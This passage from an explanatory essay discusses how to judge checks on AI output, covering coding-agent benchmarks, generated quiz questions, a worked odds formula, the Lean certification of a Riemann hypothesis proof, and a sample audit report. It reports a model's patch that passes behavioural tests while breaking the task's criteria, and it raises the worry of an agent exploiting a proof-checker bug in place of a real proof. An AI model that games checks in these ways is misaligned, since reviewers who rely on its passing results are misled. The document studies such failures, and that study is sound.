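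Tests check the patch's behavior, and a model judges qualities such as readability. Another check runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they must fail, since a test that passes there can't detect the problem. Each task's author also tests the criteria, first by trying to pass with a deliberately wrong solution and then by writing a valid one that the criteria might wrongly reject.

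One task was to write a single function to print all of a program's warnings. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error output. The program prints the same text either way, so a test of its behavior would pass. But if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, the first line would go to one place and the rest to another, which is a blocker under the task's criteria.

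Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) uses larger tasks and adds 43% more blockers, many of them for requirements that an agent has to infer. For example, if a report mentions a bug in one place and similar code has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version. The score is a weighted total and nobody made a live decision about the patches, so it does not mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of them.

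Maintainers' past decisions are also an imperfect standard. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the code the project merged. While auditing the tasks, Cognition found a security vulnerability in one project's merged version and reported it to the maintainers.

Even a merge doesn't show that the people involved were better off. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI than without it, although the best models at the time could resolve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR suggests that the slowdown is slightly less surprising given the gap between tests and maintainers' standards.

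Other tasks have given the opposite result. *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that turns written requirements into formal models of a system, such as an underwater vehicle. In a study with six participants, the pipeline made development 10 to 15 times faster than modeling by hand. The time saved is an effect on users, but it doesn't show whether the models are correct. Splitting the work among several agents reliably made the outputs more valid in form, but its effect on their meaning depended on the language model used.

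### Well-formed questions and good questions

The same issue arises with teaching material, where students take the place of maintainers. In *Instructional Goal-Aligned Question Generation for Student Evaluation in Virtual Lab Settings*, Knipper, Dey and colleagues (2025) had 19 small open models write questions about simulated science experiments. A program checked formatting, such as whether the output was valid JSON and whether a fill-in-the-blank question contained a blank. Three larger models then rated the questions from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, including accuracy, fit with the teacher's goals and whether the question encouraged deeper reasoning.

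Across the 19 models, the share of outputs that parsed correlated only weakly with the average quality rating (0.39), and even that correlation depends on a few unusual models. The two smallest models did badly on both measures. LLaMA 3.1 8B had the lowest parsing rate, 22.8%, but the third-highest quality rating. Its usable outputs contained on average only one of the five question formats, apparently free-response questions. The judges rated that format highest, so the model's failures may have raised its average rating. Among the other 16 models, the correlation is 0.07.

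Across question types, the relationship was reversed. Questions that asked students to justify a claim parsed least often (70.6%) and received the highest rating, 4.52. Questions that asked for a definition or description parsed most often (83.1%) and received the second-lowest rating, 4.24. A developer who chose question types by pass rate would give students more recall questions and fewer that ask them to argue for a claim. True/false questions had the right format 99.9% of the time but scored only 2.72 for encouraging critical thinking, compared with 4.22 for free-response questions.

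Neither score measures learning. Measuring it would require giving the questions to some classes and not others, then testing what both groups knew. The quality ratings also came from models, not teachers. Four teachers tried an early version of the system, and 68% of their attempts to generate questions ended in a system error. They found the questions relevant but often too vague for the simulation, and having to edit them reduced the time saved.

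### When a pass carries weight

Outside measures are expensive enough that developers would like to know when they can rely on a pass alone. A pass multiplies the odds that an output is correct by a fixed factor:

odds after a pass = odds before × (share of correct outputs accepted ÷ share of wrong outputs accepted).

The table applies this to a set of outputs, half of which are correct before the check. The third row uses the rate at which Bhardwaj and colleagues' repaired validators accepted a new kind of faulty output, and assumes the validators accept every correct output.

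| Check | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Factor | Correct after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema check on well-formed records | 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% |
| ReqGenX's model judge | 87% | 29% | 3 | 75% |
| Repaired agent-task validators | 100% | 23.3% | 4.3 | 81% |
| An imagined strict check | 100% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 99.9% |

A pass is therefore strong evidence when very few wrong outputs can get one, the target is fixed independently of the generator, and the check covers the whole requirement. The earlier translation tests lacked an independent target because the models wrote the Lean statements themselves. Coverage matters because checking statements one at a time can't detect missing ones. In ReqGenX, the statements that models extracted from old documents were well supported by their sources, with median scores of 0.96 to 0.99 out of 1, but Ayon and colleagues found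 that they covered between 35.6% and 93.5% of a source document.

A recent proof in mathematics met all three conditions. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. It fills 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct a day later on the basis of four checks:

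- **The statement is right.** It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it.
- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
- **The code proves that statement.** Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that relies only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.
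- **The proof is valid.** Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

Without the first and third checks, compiling would mean little. Porto's pipeline accepted a file that defined a congruent number as "True", and someone could redefine the Riemann hypothesis the same way in a library and prove it in one line. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ruled out two other ways the files could compile without proving the hypothesis. The copy of Mathlib behind the proof matched the official one byte for byte, and the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added the conclusion as an assumption.

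The fourth check guards against faults in the checker itself. Every Lean proof must pass a small checking program called the kernel. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that people knew of very few serious bugs in the kernel until 2026, when AI models became good at finding them. Some users then worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner has not seen an agent do so without being asked. He built con-leche, one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, and it comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof.

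Other Lean code shows what happens when the target is less secure. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, warns that AI-written Lean code needs further tests before anyone relies on it. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, Xena estimates that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. In one of those papers, OpenAI claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in the code is only an intermediate corollary. OpenAI had never described the code as proving more. The code compiles, and what it proves is true, but a reader who took "checked in Lean" to mean that the whole paper had been checked would be mistaken.

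Wei and colleagues' pipeline writes a model of how the underwater vehicle's safety controller behaves. A separate program then tries to prove that the modeled controller never reaches a state in which it can do nothing and never runs forever without responding. The program checks both properties exhaustively, and the language model doesn't define them, so the proof is strong evidence for both. But a controller with both properties could still steer toward an obstacle. The proof also applies only to the model of the controller, so the engineers would still have to show that the real vehicle behaves like the model.

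### A report for one imagined system

Most pipelines can't meet all three conditions, so their developers need to publish several numbers and state what conclusion each one supports. Suppose the developers of the pump-record pipeline test it on 1,000 shift logs. Their validator applies the schema and cross-field rules and requires every pump in a record to appear in the log. The repair loop allows three attempts.

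Two maintenance engineers then compare 240 accepted records with the operators' logs. The records include random samples of 120 that passed at the first attempt and 120 that needed repair, but the engineers don't know which are which. The plant also runs a trial on 400 later shifts, in which 200 randomly chosen crews receive the pipeline's summary along with the log and the others receive only the log. A supervisor records whether each crew missed an open task, without knowing which crews had the summary.

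| Measure | Result (95% interval) | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Passed at the first attempt | 720 of 1,000 (72%) | The model usually meets the validator's rules unaided |
| Passed within three attempts | 970 of 1,000 (97%) | Other software can read 97% of the records, and 30 logs need a person |
| First-attempt passes that are correct | 114 of 120, or 95% (90% to 98%) | Most of these records match the log |
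| Repaired passes that are correct | 90 of 120, or 75% (67% to 82%) | About a quarter of these records are wrong |
| Logs that yield a correct accepted record | 87% (84% to 91%) | The pipeline handles about seven logs in eight correctly |
| Crews that missed an open task | 9% with the summary, 15% without (from 12.3 points fewer to 0.3 more) | The summary may help, but the trial can't rule out no effect |

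The 87% figure weights each audit by the number of records it represents. If 95% of the 720 first-attempt passes and 75% of the 250 repaired records are correct, that gives 684 and about 188 correct records, or roughly 872 out of 1,000 logs.

The results apply only to this plant's logs, this version of the model and these rules, and the developers would have to repeat the audit after changing any of them. The trial's interval assumes that each shift has a different crew. If the same people worked several shifts, the results from those shifts would be correlated and the interval should be wider.

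The separate audits show that the plant could reduce the number of wrong records sent out without review from nearly 100 to about 36 by having people review the 250 repaired records as well as the 30 rejected logs.
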